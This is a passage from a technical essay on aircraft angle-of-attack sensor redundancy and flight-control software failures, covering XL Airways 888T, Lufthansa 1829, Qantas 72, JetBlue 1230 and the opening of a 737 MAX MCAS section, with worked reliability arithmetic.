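Each frozen reading is then |a − b|/3 from the mean, and the working reading is 2|a − b|/3 from it. As the readings diverge, the working one therefore reaches any threshold first. With readings of 4, 4 and 13 degrees, the mean is 7. The frozen vanes are 3 degrees from the mean and the working vane is 6 degrees from it, so a threshold of 5 degrees would remove the only correct reading and leave two false ones that agree exactly.

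Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), an engineer's analysis, concludes that the Perpignan accident revealed the flaw in majority rule among three sensors. Any vote fails when the majority is wrong, but other data on this aircraft contradicted the two frozen vanes. The flight augmentation computers estimate the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while the flight management system subtracts the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The two estimates drifted apart, and a "CHECK GW" message (for gross weight) appeared on a screen that pilots use mainly for entering data. The crew did not notice it, and even if they had, they would have needed to know the system well to connect a message about weight with a frozen vane.

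The pitch angle was stronger evidence. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is the pitch angle minus the climb angle, or plus the descent angle. When the stall warning first sounded, the nose was 18.6 degrees up and the aircraft was flying almost level, which implies an angle of attack of about 20 degrees. The frozen vanes still read about 4. The pitch angle comes from the inertial units, which do not depend on the vanes. This check needs a wide margin, because a 5-knot vertical gust at 100 knots changes the true angle of attack by about 3 degrees, but the gap here was around 15.

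### A test with no other safeguard

The crew was testing the protection that the frozen vanes had disabled. In the procedure the Flight Safety Foundation describes, the pilot stabilises the aircraft at the lowest speed the autopilot will accept, closes the throttles and slows by one knot per second. At a certain angle of attack, the automatic trim stops and the speed brakes, if extended, retract. If the pilot pulls the stick back further, the engines automatically go to full thrust. Finally, the pilot disconnects the automatic thrust and pulls the stick fully back, and the aircraft should hold an angle of attack just below the stall.

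Airbus wrote this procedure for its own test crews. Its manual sets the check at 14,000 feet, and the Foundation gives 10,000 feet as the lowest permitted height. The crew must avoid icing conditions beforehand, know the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight, and decide in advance how to stop the check if the protection does not work. That last instruction makes the test safe because it gives the crew a limit that does not depend on the system under test.

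The crew had no such limit. None of the three pilots had trained as a test crew, and the Air New Zealand pilot had never done this kind of flight. An air traffic controller had refused to let them manoeuvre among ordinary traffic, so they fitted the checks in where they could. They began the low-speed check at about 4,000 feet, on the approach to Perpignan, while another controller was asking for their intentions. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot gave him no numbers and told him to keep slowing until the automatic thrust came on.

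The speed scale on their displays did not help them. In level flight, the speed at which the wing will reach a given limiting angle follows from the lift formula and the present speed and angle:

V_limit = V √( C(α) / C(α_limit) )

If the measured α is frozen, the ratio under the square root stays the same as long as the flaps do not move, so the displayed limit is a fixed fraction of the current speed. If that fraction were 0.7, an aircraft at 140 knots would show a limit of 98 knots, and at 107 knots it would show 75. The pilots could not reach the marker however slowly they flew. Albright confirms that the displayed limits were too low and proportional to airspeed.

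The aircraft slowed through 107 knots, the minimum speed at which the protection should have held it. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots, the vane on sensor 3 triggered the stall warning, although its reading had no effect on the protections. The crew had been waiting for the protection to act, but the programme of checks they had with them listed the speeds at which they should have stopped.

### Full nose-up trim

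In the 35 seconds before the warning, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail from 4.4 degrees nose-up to its limit of 11.2 degrees. Working protection would have stopped the trim much earlier. The frozen vanes therefore removed the limit on angle of attack and let the tail reach a position that made recovery harder.

The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, as pilots learned to do when approaching a stall. The aircraft rolled to the left and then 50 degrees to the right. The uneven airflow from this motion made the measured speeds diverge. The computers treated the disagreement as a failure of all three air data units, rejected the speed data, and went from normal law straight to direct law. They had earlier accepted two frozen vanes as healthy because the vanes agreed.

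Both main displays showed "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", an instruction to trim by hand, but nobody reacted. Fifteen seconds after the warning began, the recovery seemed to have worked. The wings were nearly level, the nose was 7 degrees up, the speed was 138 knots and the warning had stopped. Then the nose began to rise again. The captain pushed the stick to its forward stop, but the elevators could not overcome the combined effect of the trimmed tail, the full thrust and the increasing speed. The nose reached 57 degrees above the horizon, the speed dropped below 40 knots, and the aircraft fell into the sea. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

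To regain control, the captain had to turn the trim wheel forward or reduce thrust for more than a moment. Both went against habit, since the computers trim the aircraft on ordinary flights and the stall drill called for more thrust. In normal law, the automatic trim might have moved the tail back from its limit as he pushed the stick forward, but the reversion had turned the automatic trim off and left the tail where it was.

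The BEA attributed the accident to the improvised demonstration and to the blockage that kept the protections from acting. Its four recommendations, as David and Sartorius list them, covered flights without paying passengers, the approval of equipment, changes of control law, and stall recovery. None of them addressed the comparison that had accepted two frozen vanes. An ordinary crew does not fly slowly enough to need the protection, so the omission is understandable if the danger lies in the test. But frozen vanes can also trigger the protection when it is not needed, even in an ordinary climb.

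### Lufthansa 1829: a normal reading becomes too high

EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012), an emergency directive from the European aviation regulator, had already described an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors froze during a climb. When the Mach number increased, the autopilot disconnected and the angle-of-attack protection activated. EASA suspected the conical plates under the sensors, and in early 2013 it ordered operators of the A320 family to replace them with flat ones.

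On 5 November 2014 an A321 left Bilbao for Munich in rain. The BFU found that all three angle-of-attack vanes worked normally at take-off. About eight minutes later, as the aircraft climbed through roughly 19,500 feet in air at −35°C, vanes 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other. The computers took the angle of attack to be 4.5 degrees, its correct value when the vanes froze, for the next hour and a half.

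The protection starts at a threshold angle of attack, which Airbus calls AlphaProt. A higher limit, AlphaMax, is the largest angle the pilot can command with the stick fully back. Both fall as the Mach number rises, as the stall warning's threshold does. At Mach 0.675, AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax was 5.8. The frozen reading of 4.5 degrees was now above AlphaProt, although the wing was in no danger. Its true angle of attack had fallen as the aircraft gained speed.

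The captain noticed that the band marking the protection speeds on his display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate, a sensible response to the apparent lack of speed. But accelerating raised the Mach number, which lowered the angle-of-attack threshold further.

Then he disconnected the autopilot. With the autopilot on, the protection waits until the measured angle exceeds the threshold by one degree, but with it off, the protection acts as soon as the angle reaches the threshold. The measured angle was 0.3 degrees above the threshold, so disconnecting the autopilot activated the protection at once. Leaving it on would only have delayed the problem, because the autopilot would have disconnected by itself at a higher Mach number, as it did on the A330 in 2012.

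### Why the nose went down against the stick

While the protection is active, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. Releasing the stick commands AlphaProt, holding it fully back commands AlphaMax, and positions in between command angles in between. The computers move the elevators until the measured angle matches the commanded one.

The computers lowered the nose to bring the measured angle down from 4.5 degrees to 4.2, but the vanes were frozen and the reading stayed at 4.5, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The aircraft picked up speed in the descent, the threshold fell, and the gap between the reading and the target widened.

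The pilot could stop this only by commanding exactly the frozen value. If the command varies evenly with stick position, an assumption made here for illustration, the share of rearward travel needed at Mach 0.675 was

(4.5 − 4.2) / (5.8 − 4.2) ≈ 0.19

or about a fifth. At Mach 0.79 the crew had to hold the stick about two-thirds back to keep level. In effect, the neutral position of the stick had moved most of the way to the rear stop. At a high enough Mach number AlphaMax itself would drop below 4.5 degrees, and even a stick held fully back would command a lower nose. EASA (2014) issued an emergency directive over this danger a month after the flight.

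On Lufthansa 1829, the co-pilot gradually pulled the stick back over 15 seconds, to as much as three-quarters of its travel, but the nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below it. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he said that the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. By then the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The nose began to rise, and the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, down from just below 31,000.

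The pitch angle and rate of descent suggest that the true angle of attack was around 2 degrees when the captain took control, so the wing was far from stalling. The same method gives a little under 4 degrees just before the dive, less than a degree from the frozen reading. A comparison with inertial data would easily have exposed the frozen vanes at Perpignan, but over Spain it might not have revealed them until the aircraft was already diving.

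During the dive, 62 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected air data unit 3, which had the working vane. Its reading had moved too far from those of the two frozen vanes because it was following the aircraft's actual motion.

### Switching off a healthy unit

The captain now had to hold the stick more than halfway back just to fly level. The autopilot would not engage, and the trim could not take over the load because the protection blocks nose-up trim beyond the position it had when the protection activated. The pilots confirmed their airspeed by comparing pitch and thrust with the values in their handbook. They searched the handbook for a suitable procedure but found none. Resetting the two flight augmentation computers one after the other changed nothing.

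They then exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians. The aircraft's maintenance system had logged a fault against angle-of-attack sensor 3, the one that was working. The technicians suggested reading out the three angles and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3. The crew switched it off at 8.36, about half an hour after the dive, but this had no effect because the computers had already stopped using that unit.

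Sixteen minutes later, after looking at the angles, the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen and reading too high. They advised switching off units 1 and 2 if the problem continued, and warned that this would put the aircraft in alternate law. A further message suggested that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. At 8.59 the crew switched off unit 2. With unit 3 already rejected, the flight control computers had only one unit left and reverted to alternate law. The stick returned to normal, and the automatic trim and the autopilot worked again. The crew used the remaining flight time to get used to the degraded system and prepare for landing.

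On Lufthansa 1829 the protection itself was causing the danger, whereas on Air France 447 the reversion removed protection that the pilots turned out to need. An Airbus has no single switch that disconnects its flight computers, so the Lufthansa crew could remove the protection only by switching off air data units, which the computers treated as further sensor failures. It took nearly an hour and help from the ground to work this out.

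On 8 December 2014 Airbus turned the improvised solution into a procedure, telling operators of the A320 family to respond to a false activation by switching off two of the three air data units. The next day EASA made the procedure mandatory, and operators had to add it to the flight manual before each aircraft's next flight after 11 December. Similar instructions followed for the A330 and A340. The procedure is easier than what the Lufthansa crew had to do, because pilots can switch off any two units without working out which vanes have frozen. However, it removes the stall protection, and the remaining stall warning may be unreliable if the last unit is connected to a frozen vane.

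### The same fault with opposite effects

| | XL Airways 888T | Lufthansa 1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readings | 4.2 and 3.8 degrees | About 4.5 degrees |
| Where the vanes froze | In cruise at 32,000 feet | In the climb, at about 19,500 feet |
| What the aircraft did next | Slowed to 99 knots with flaps and landing gear down | Accelerated to Mach 0.675 and beyond |
| True angle of attack (estimate) | Rose to about 20 degrees | Fell to about 2 degrees |
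| Angle-of-attack protection | Never acted, and the aircraft stalled | Acted on an aircraft that was flying normally |
| Automatic trim | Ran to the nose-up stop | Could not move further nose-up |

A reading of about 4 degrees was much too low for a slow aircraft with its flaps out and slightly too high for a fast one. Moving the threshold would not have solved both problems, and the protection would still have depended on a frozen reading. A higher threshold would have delayed the Lufthansa dive but would not have helped the XL Airways crew, whose measured angle would never have reached it. A lower threshold would have set off the Lufthansa dive sooner.

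### What a shared cause does to the odds

The earlier arithmetic for pitot probes covered all three failing at once, but two frozen vanes are enough to win a vote. Suppose that each vane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight. There are three ways to pick two sensors out of three, so the chance that two fail independently is about

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures come from a cause that affects the sensors together, such as one rinse or one cloud. The chance of such a shared failure is

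0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100,000

which is more than 300 times as high. The independent failures then hardly count. Sensors ten times as reliable would cut the independent figure a hundredfold but the shared figure only tenfold, if the shared fraction stayed the same. A fourth sensor of the same make would leave the shared figure roughly where it was. What helps is reducing the shared fraction, for example by using sensors of different designs or checking them against a measurement of another kind.

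These numbers are illustrative, and the real rate of double blockages that cause trouble must be far lower than 1 in 100,000 flights. Satcom Guru counted only a couple of cases on the A320 and A321. To cause trouble, the vanes must freeze at matching angles so that the computers accept them, and the aircraft must fly in a way that makes the error matter. Other blockages may have gone unnoticed because the ice melted during descent. Several sources gave the BFU analyses of how often vanes had given constant readings in recorded flights, but their methods differed, and the BFU had not yet worked out a probability when it published its interim report.

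### New sensors and new monitoring

The BFU watched the manufacturer examine the three Lufthansa sensors and saw no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Regulators therefore acted on the general record of those sensor models. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) says that certain sensors from UTC Aerospace, and older ones from Sextant/Thomson, seemed more susceptible to bad weather than a newer Thales model designed for heavy rain. It gave operators seven months to replace the affected sensors on the A318 and A321, and 22 months on the A319 and A320.

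On aircraft with UTC Aerospace sensors, operators had to replace only the captain's and first officer's sensors, and one version of the old sensor could stay in the standby position. These aircraft then have two makes of sensor, which reduces the chance that one weakness blocks all three. But the two new sensors are identical and feed units 1 and 2, so if a shared fault froze both, they would still outvote the third.

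The FAA passed the emergency procedure on to American operators in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015). A later, separate rule addressed the sensor comparison itself by requiring new software for the computers that control the elevators and ailerons across the A320 family. The new standard, L97+, has enhanced monitoring to detect blocked vanes, including several at once. The rule is intended to prevent the protection from activating wrongly, as it did on the Lufthansa flight. Detecting the blockage would also help a crew like that of XL Airways 888T, who did not know their protection was missing.

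Detecting several blocked vanes requires a method other than voting. One possibility is to check whether each vane moves when the aircraft's pitch or speed changes, which would work even if all three had frozen at the same angle. This check is weakest in smooth cruise, when even a healthy vane hardly moves, and the XL Airways vanes froze in cruise.

EASA's *AD 2019-0309* (2019) confirmed the emergency procedure's benefit for unmodified aircraft but required its removal from the manuals of aircraft that had received the required modifications. A crew that follows the procedure gives up stall protection to escape a false activation. This is a poor trade on a modified aircraft, where new sensors make a false activation much less likely and the warning on the display may be real.

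## One faulty unit pitches the aircraft down: Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230

The vote failed at Perpignan because two of the three sensors were wrong. On Qantas 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, only one of the three air data units was faulty, but the flight control computers still acted on its false readings and twice pushed the nose down. JetBlue 1230, an A320, pitched down in cruise on 30 October 2025. The reported fault was in a flight control computer, so comparing sensors could not have caught it.

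### Two minutes of false data

The A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 303 passengers and 12 crew. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), air data unit 1 began sending out spikes, short bursts of wrong values, for every measurement it supplied at 12.40 local time. Many occurred because the unit's processor labelled the value of one measurement as another, as if an altitude had been marked as an angle of attack. The unit flagged its inertial data as invalid, and the crew saw a message about the inertial half, but the unit sent out its air data, including the spikes, as valid.

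The autopilot disconnected within two seconds. The captain flew by hand, using the standby instruments and the first officer's display because his own speed and altitude readings were fluctuating. Two minutes after the first spike, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. He pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The flight recorder measured a vertical load of −0.8 g near the centre of gravity, and the load at the back of the cabin probably went beyond −1.2 g. At a negative load, anyone without a seat belt rises to the ceiling. The aircraft lost another 400 feet in a second, weaker pitch-down less than three minutes later.

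The pitch-downs injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, twelve of them seriously. Another 39 people received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts undone. The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the Australian coast, and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

### How the computers chose an angle of attack

For most measurements, the A330's three primary flight control computers used the median of the three units' values. For angle of attack, they used the average of angles 1 and 2, one from each side of the fuselage, with angle 3 used mainly for comparison. Vane 1 is on the left, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the median wrong too.

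An average is more exposed than a median to one bad value, so the designers added safeguards. In simplified form, the computers followed four rules:

1. Twenty-five times a second, compare each angle with the median of the three. If one differs by more than a set threshold for longer than one second, reject that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal operation, use the average of angles 1 and 2, and limit how fast that average can change.
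3. If angle 1 or angle 2 moves too far from the median, stop using new readings and hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds end, take the current average of angles 1 and 2 once, with no limit on its rate of change and no comparison with the median. Then return to rule 2.

Airbus told the ATSB that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could rely on an old angle of attack during a rapid manoeuvre. The designers therefore made the computers take a current value after each hold before starting another.

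These rules handled the faults the designers anticipated. If vane 1 jumps to a wrong value and stays there, the computers reject unit 1 after one second under rule 1 and switch to the average of angles 2 and 3 at 1.2 seconds. If vane 1 gives a single short spike, the spike is over before the hold ends. A reading that drifts away slowly has a small effect until it crosses the threshold, and then the computers treat it like a jump. Rule 4 is dangerous only if the reading is wrong when the hold starts, recovers soon enough to escape rejection, and is wrong again when the hold ends.

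### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation. The readings below follow that simulation, except for the length of the first spike, the start of the second and the readings of vane 3, which are assumptions made here for illustration.

| Seconds after the first spike begins | Angle 1 | Angle 2 | Angle 3 | Angle used | What the computers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
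| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Averaged angles 1 and 2 |
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Noticed the deviation and held the last good value |
| 0.4 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Kept holding, and did not reject unit 1 because the spike was too short |
| 1.0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Kept holding |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | About 26° | Took the average of 50.6 and 2.3 without checking it |
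| 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling from 26° | Limited how fast the value could return to normal |

The second spike was already present when the hold ended, so it did not start another hold. At 26 degrees the computers treated the wing as about to stall. The angle-of-attack protection moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and anti pitch-up compensation added 6 degrees. The compensation exists because the tips of a swept wing can stall first at high Mach numbers, which moves the lift forward and tends to raise the nose.

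The rate limit prolonged the effect of the fault. Rule 4 skipped the limit when the false value came in, but rule 2 applied it when the true value returned, so the angle the computers used fell back only gradually. A spike that lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold left the captain's stick with no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

Averaging also kept the spike from triggering another check. The computers drop to alternate law, and so lose angle-of-attack protection, when the angle they are using goes outside −10 to +30 degrees. The spike was far outside this range, but the average was inside it. With vane 2 at 2.3 degrees, a spike would have had to exceed 57.7 degrees to push the average past 30.

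### Why the spare computers did not help

All three primary computers used the same rules. Different teams wrote the software for each computer's command and monitoring channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the second spike. They did so at slightly different moments because their clocks are not synchronised, and this caused the monitoring channel of computer 1 to register a fault in the elevator position. Computer 1 then lost control of the elevators, but it had already pitched the aircraft down. Computer 2 took over and pitched the aircraft down again less than three minutes later.

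The second pitch-down was weaker because so many computers had recorded faults that the system reverted to alternate law partway through. This removed the angle-of-attack protection and left only the 6 degrees from the anti pitch-up function. The reversion was a side effect of the clocks, since no monitor had established that the angle of attack was false. The computer faults also left none of the three primary computers able to run the automatic trim, which led the crew to think the aircraft was in direct law.

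### Warnings the crew could not silence

Stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding for the rest of the flight. Each lasted only as long as the false value that triggered it, and the next spike set off another. Messages that the crew had cleared from the ECAM, the screen that lists faults, also came back with a new chime and went to the top of the list, so the pilots could not work through them. They told investigators that the constant noise was a significant distraction.

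To stop the warnings at their source, the crew had to cut off the air data half of unit 1, but no message told them to. The fault message identified only the inertial half, and its only instruction was to switch the captain's attitude and heading display to unit 3. The computers could have rejected the air data, but rule 1 required a deviation longer than one second, and a rejection would not have produced a message for the crew.

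Airbus needed three versions of a procedure to deal with this (ATSB, 2011). Eight days after the accident, it told crews who saw the inertial fault message to switch off both halves of the unit. A December version covered cases in which the "off" lights did not come on. On 27 December 2008 a different unit failed in the same way on another Qantas A330, this time without an upset. In January Airbus told crews to turn the unit's rotary selector off as well, so that no other system would use its data. Even if the Qantas 72 crew had guessed which button to press, that might not have stopped other systems from using the faulty data.

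### What the safety assessment had missed

The first design for the A330 and A340 copied the A320's rules, which had no 1.2-second hold. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the rules and added the hold. The redesign fixed the kind of error that later affected XL Airways 888T, in which two wrong vanes outvote the correct one, but it also allowed bad data from a single faulty unit to get through.

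The safety assessment of the new rules had listed a nose-down command from the angle-of-attack protection that the crew could not counteract, which is almost exactly what happened on Qantas 72. It rated this "hazardous", one level below catastrophic. But it identified only one cause, two air data units being wrong at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion flight hours. Airbus said it had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the rules could handle them. It knew spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. The manufacturer of the air data units had not listed repeated, undetected spikes as a possible failure.

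The difference between a few spikes and many is larger than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that each spike lasts 0.4 seconds. A second spike gets past rule 4 if it begins between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the first. If a ten-hour flight has two spikes at random times, the chance of this is

2 × 0.4 / 36,000 ≈ 1 in 45,000

If a failing unit instead produces a spike every ten seconds on average, each spike has about a 4% chance of being followed by another in the dangerous window, so about four in every 100 would get through. The number of dangerous pairs grows roughly with the square of the spike rate, because any two spikes can form a pair. Years of service experience with isolated spikes therefore gave almost no information about a unit that produced them continually.

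The European regulator had little chance to find the gap. EASA and Airbus told investigators that the two sides had probably not discussed the change at the time, because manufacturers generally presented only their final designs. The final assessment was more than 2,000 pages long.

The design still met the certification rules. Qantas 72 was the only known case of such a pitch-down command in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That rate is about 36 per billion hours, and the limit for a hazardous event is 100 per billion. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of less than one per billion. At a rate of one per billion, the chance of even one case in 28 million hours would have been under 3%. One accident gives only a rough estimate of a rate, but it suggests that the calculation had left something out.

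The ATSB accepted the "hazardous" rating and thought a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the protection waits two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected a reading that stayed wrong that long. The anti pitch-up function is inactive when the flaps or landing gear are down. In Airbus's simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the pilots did nothing.

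### The redesign

The new rules still use the average of angles 1 and 2, but they drop the hold. They add more comparisons between the three angles and a monitor that checks each one for oscillation. If a reading keeps jumping, the computers reject its unit for the rest of the flight, and the warning system stops using that unit for stall warnings. Qantas had the interim version on its A330s by November 2009, and EASA had certified the new software for all but one A330 and A340 model by the end of 2011. Airbus also checked the rules for other measurements and found some weaknesses against repeated spikes, but these mattered only when one of the three units was already out of use.

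Nobody found out why the unit had failed. The ATSB knew of three such failures in 128 million hours of operation. Two were in this unit, which had also failed on the same aircraft in September 2006. Switching the unit off and on again fixed the problem each time. The investigators considered software errors, hardware faults, vibration and radio interference unlikely causes. They had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Because the cause was unknown, the unit's manufacturer could do little to prevent the failure and worked on detecting it instead.

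### JetBlue 1230

JetBlue 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in clear, smooth air, when its nose dropped. NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM* (2025), an independent copy of the US investigators' account, records that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and that 18 passengers and four flight attendants, of the 124 people aboard, had minor injuries. The autopilot stayed engaged, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

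The suspect part was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC). The A320 has two, which calculate commands for the surfaces that control pitch and roll. After Lufthansa 1829, regulators had ordered airlines to update the ELAC software so that it would detect blocked vanes. According to the airline's fault report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, recorder data pointed to ELAC 2 and mechanics replaced it.

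According to the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other. The notice relies on information from the American authorities, so it is not independent confirmation. It also does not establish whether the fault triggered the switchover or the switchover was part of the fault.

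### The recall

On 28 November 2025 Airbus told airlines to remove version L104 of the software from one type of ELAC before the next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) gives the worst case as an elevator movement that exceeds the aircraft's structural strength. EASA and the FAA made the instruction mandatory the same day. The order applied to about 6,000 aircraft, some 60% of the A320 family in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Most needed only a return to the previous version, L103+, which Airbus estimated would take three working hours. About 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware. Many airlines did the work overnight, but Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled around 90 flights.

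EASA has since said that a software update introduced the susceptibility and that it became apparent on JetBlue 1230. In its list of modifications, Airbus describes L104 as supporting a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard". As with the A330's 1.2-second hold, a change intended as an improvement appears to have introduced a new vulnerability.

On 8 July 2026 EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). The new directive keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft, identifies the banned computers by part number, and allows airlines to fit approved later versions as well as L103+. It is more cautious about the cause than EASA's public statement, calling an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and not mentioning radiation.

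### How firmly radiation is established as the cause

The US investigators have not confirmed radiation as the cause either. In preliminary findings published in January 2026, they reported that Airbus had identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. Thales examined the computers in France with investigators present, but the published account does not give the results, and the investigation was still open.

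The radiation explanation came from Airbus, which told airlines that the computer was vulnerable "in case of exposure to solar flares" and referred publicly to intense solar radiation. A fast particle can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, without damaging the chip, an error that engineers call a single event upset. *Single Event Upset*, published by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, says that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. That reasoning is reliable only if Airbus considered every plausible cause, and a flipped bit may leave no evidence for examiners to find.

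The evidence that the Sun caused the upset is weak. Solar particles reach the atmosphere in large numbers during proton events, and SIDC notes that none was in progress in late October. It considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible source. That autumn's large solar storm came on 11 November, twelve days after the flight, and raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its usual level. Some popular accounts, such as Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight*, linked the upset to the solar activity that produced that season's auroras. Cosmic rays arrive all the time. If storms brought ten times the normal level for ten hours a year, they would account for only about 1% of the year's particles. An error on an ordinary day is therefore more likely to come from cosmic rays.

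The evidence that software played a role is stronger, because it does not depend on where the particle came from. Airbus says that earlier versions running on the same type of computer are not affected. Particles strike that hardware equally often whichever version it runs, so the older versions must have tolerated or corrected an error that reached the elevators under L104. But if a particle did not cause the upset, going back to L103+ may have removed a real weakness without removing the cause of the upset.

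### Faults that fit neither rule

The A330's rules in effect sorted faults by how long they lasted. Rule 1 caught anything longer than a second, and the hold handled anything shorter. Neither covered a unit that failed, recovered and failed again, although the designers had considered single spikes of this kind. The oscillation monitor detects this pattern, but engineers added it after they had seen the fault, and it may miss the next unfamiliar one.

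A check that rejects physically impossible values, whatever their cause, depends less on guessing the pattern of bad data. The true angle of attack could not have risen by 24 degrees during a 1.2-second hold unless the aircraft had rotated at about 20 degrees per second or met air rising at roughly 200 knots. The accelerometers and gyroscopes in the two healthy units would have registered either event. However, such a check would not have caught the frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 before the dive.

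Qantas 72 also had an earlier warning sign. The inertial half of unit 1 reported a fault two minutes before the first pitch-down, but the computers evaluated the two halves separately and kept using the unit's air data. Under the procedure Airbus issued after the accident, a fault in one half is a reason to distrust both. The drawback is that discarding good air data because of an inertial fault leaves the aircraft with only two units to compare.

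Better sensor checks would not have helped JetBlue 1230 if the error arose inside the ELAC, after the sensor data had arrived. Only a check on the computer's output, such as comparing the command and monitoring channels, can catch that kind of error, and such a check needs time to confirm a difference before it acts. On Qantas 72, computer 1 stopped controlling the elevators about two seconds after they moved, and by then most of the harm was probably done.

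## Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim that trusted one sensor

On Qantas 72, false data from a faulty air data unit passed checks that compared it with data from two healthy units. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but an automatic trim function called MCAS acted on one without checking the other. False readings from a single vane led to the crashes of Lion Air 610 off Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

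### Making the column heavier

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous generation of 737s and mounted them higher and farther forward. FAA (2020), the American regulator's summary of its review of the aircraft, explains that this made the control column feel too light in small parts of the flight envelope, such as tight turns and the approach to a stall. Certification rules require a stronger pull there. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the whole horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder.

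MCAS was meant to give the pilot a feel for an approaching stall, a cue that the A330's pitch law removes. It was not envelope protection, because it enforced no limit, and a pilot could keep pulling until the wing stalled. The FAA found in tests that the MAX's basic stall behaviour met the rules with and without MCAS.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. Once the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with Mach number, MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds, and by less at high speed, where the tail has more effect. The pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or disable it with the cutout switches on the centre console.

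On a 737, column switches normally stop automatic trim that works against the pilot's push or pull. MCAS bypassed the switch that responds to a pull because it had to act while the pilot was pulling. Pulling back, a pilot's first instinct when the nose drops, would therefore not stop a false activation.

### The wrong angle and its other effects

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar installed the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor, which had come from the repair firm Xtra Aerospace. On the next flight, the left and right sensor readings differed by 21 degrees from shortly after the start of the take-off roll. Indonesia's KNKT, whose findings the FAA reproduces, concluded that the firm had most likely calibrated the sensor wrongly. KNKT also said the firm should have had a written procedure for setting one switch on its test equipment.

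The air data unit checks a sensor's electrical circuit but not its calibration, so it passed on the wrong angle as valid. Several systems used it:

| System that used the angle | Effect of a falsely high reading |
|---|---|
| MCAS | Moved the tail nose-down |
| Stall warning | Shook the control column as if the wing were about to stall |
| Airspeed and altitude corrections | Made one pilot's displays differ from the other's, which could bring up "IAS DISAGREE" and "ALT DISAGREE" |
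| Comparison of the two vanes | Produced no "AOA DISAGREE" message unless the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge |

Boeing had intended the last message to be standard on every MAX. As on Air France 447, pilots could see several symptoms without receiving the message that came closest to identifying the cause. That message might not have been enough for the Lion Air crew, because it would have shown only that the two vanes' readings differed. A summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes MCAS as undisclosed, so the crew had no reason to connect a vane with the tail's movement.

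### A correction that restarted the trim

The original MCAS software reset whenever the pilot released the trim switch. If the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the tail nose-down again. Each command moved it by the full amount, regardless of the tail's current position. With a vane stuck on a high reading, the cycle could repeat for as long as the pilot kept trimming.

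If MCAS moves the tail by *m* degrees and the pilot trims back by *p* each time, the tail after *n* cycles has moved

n (m − p)

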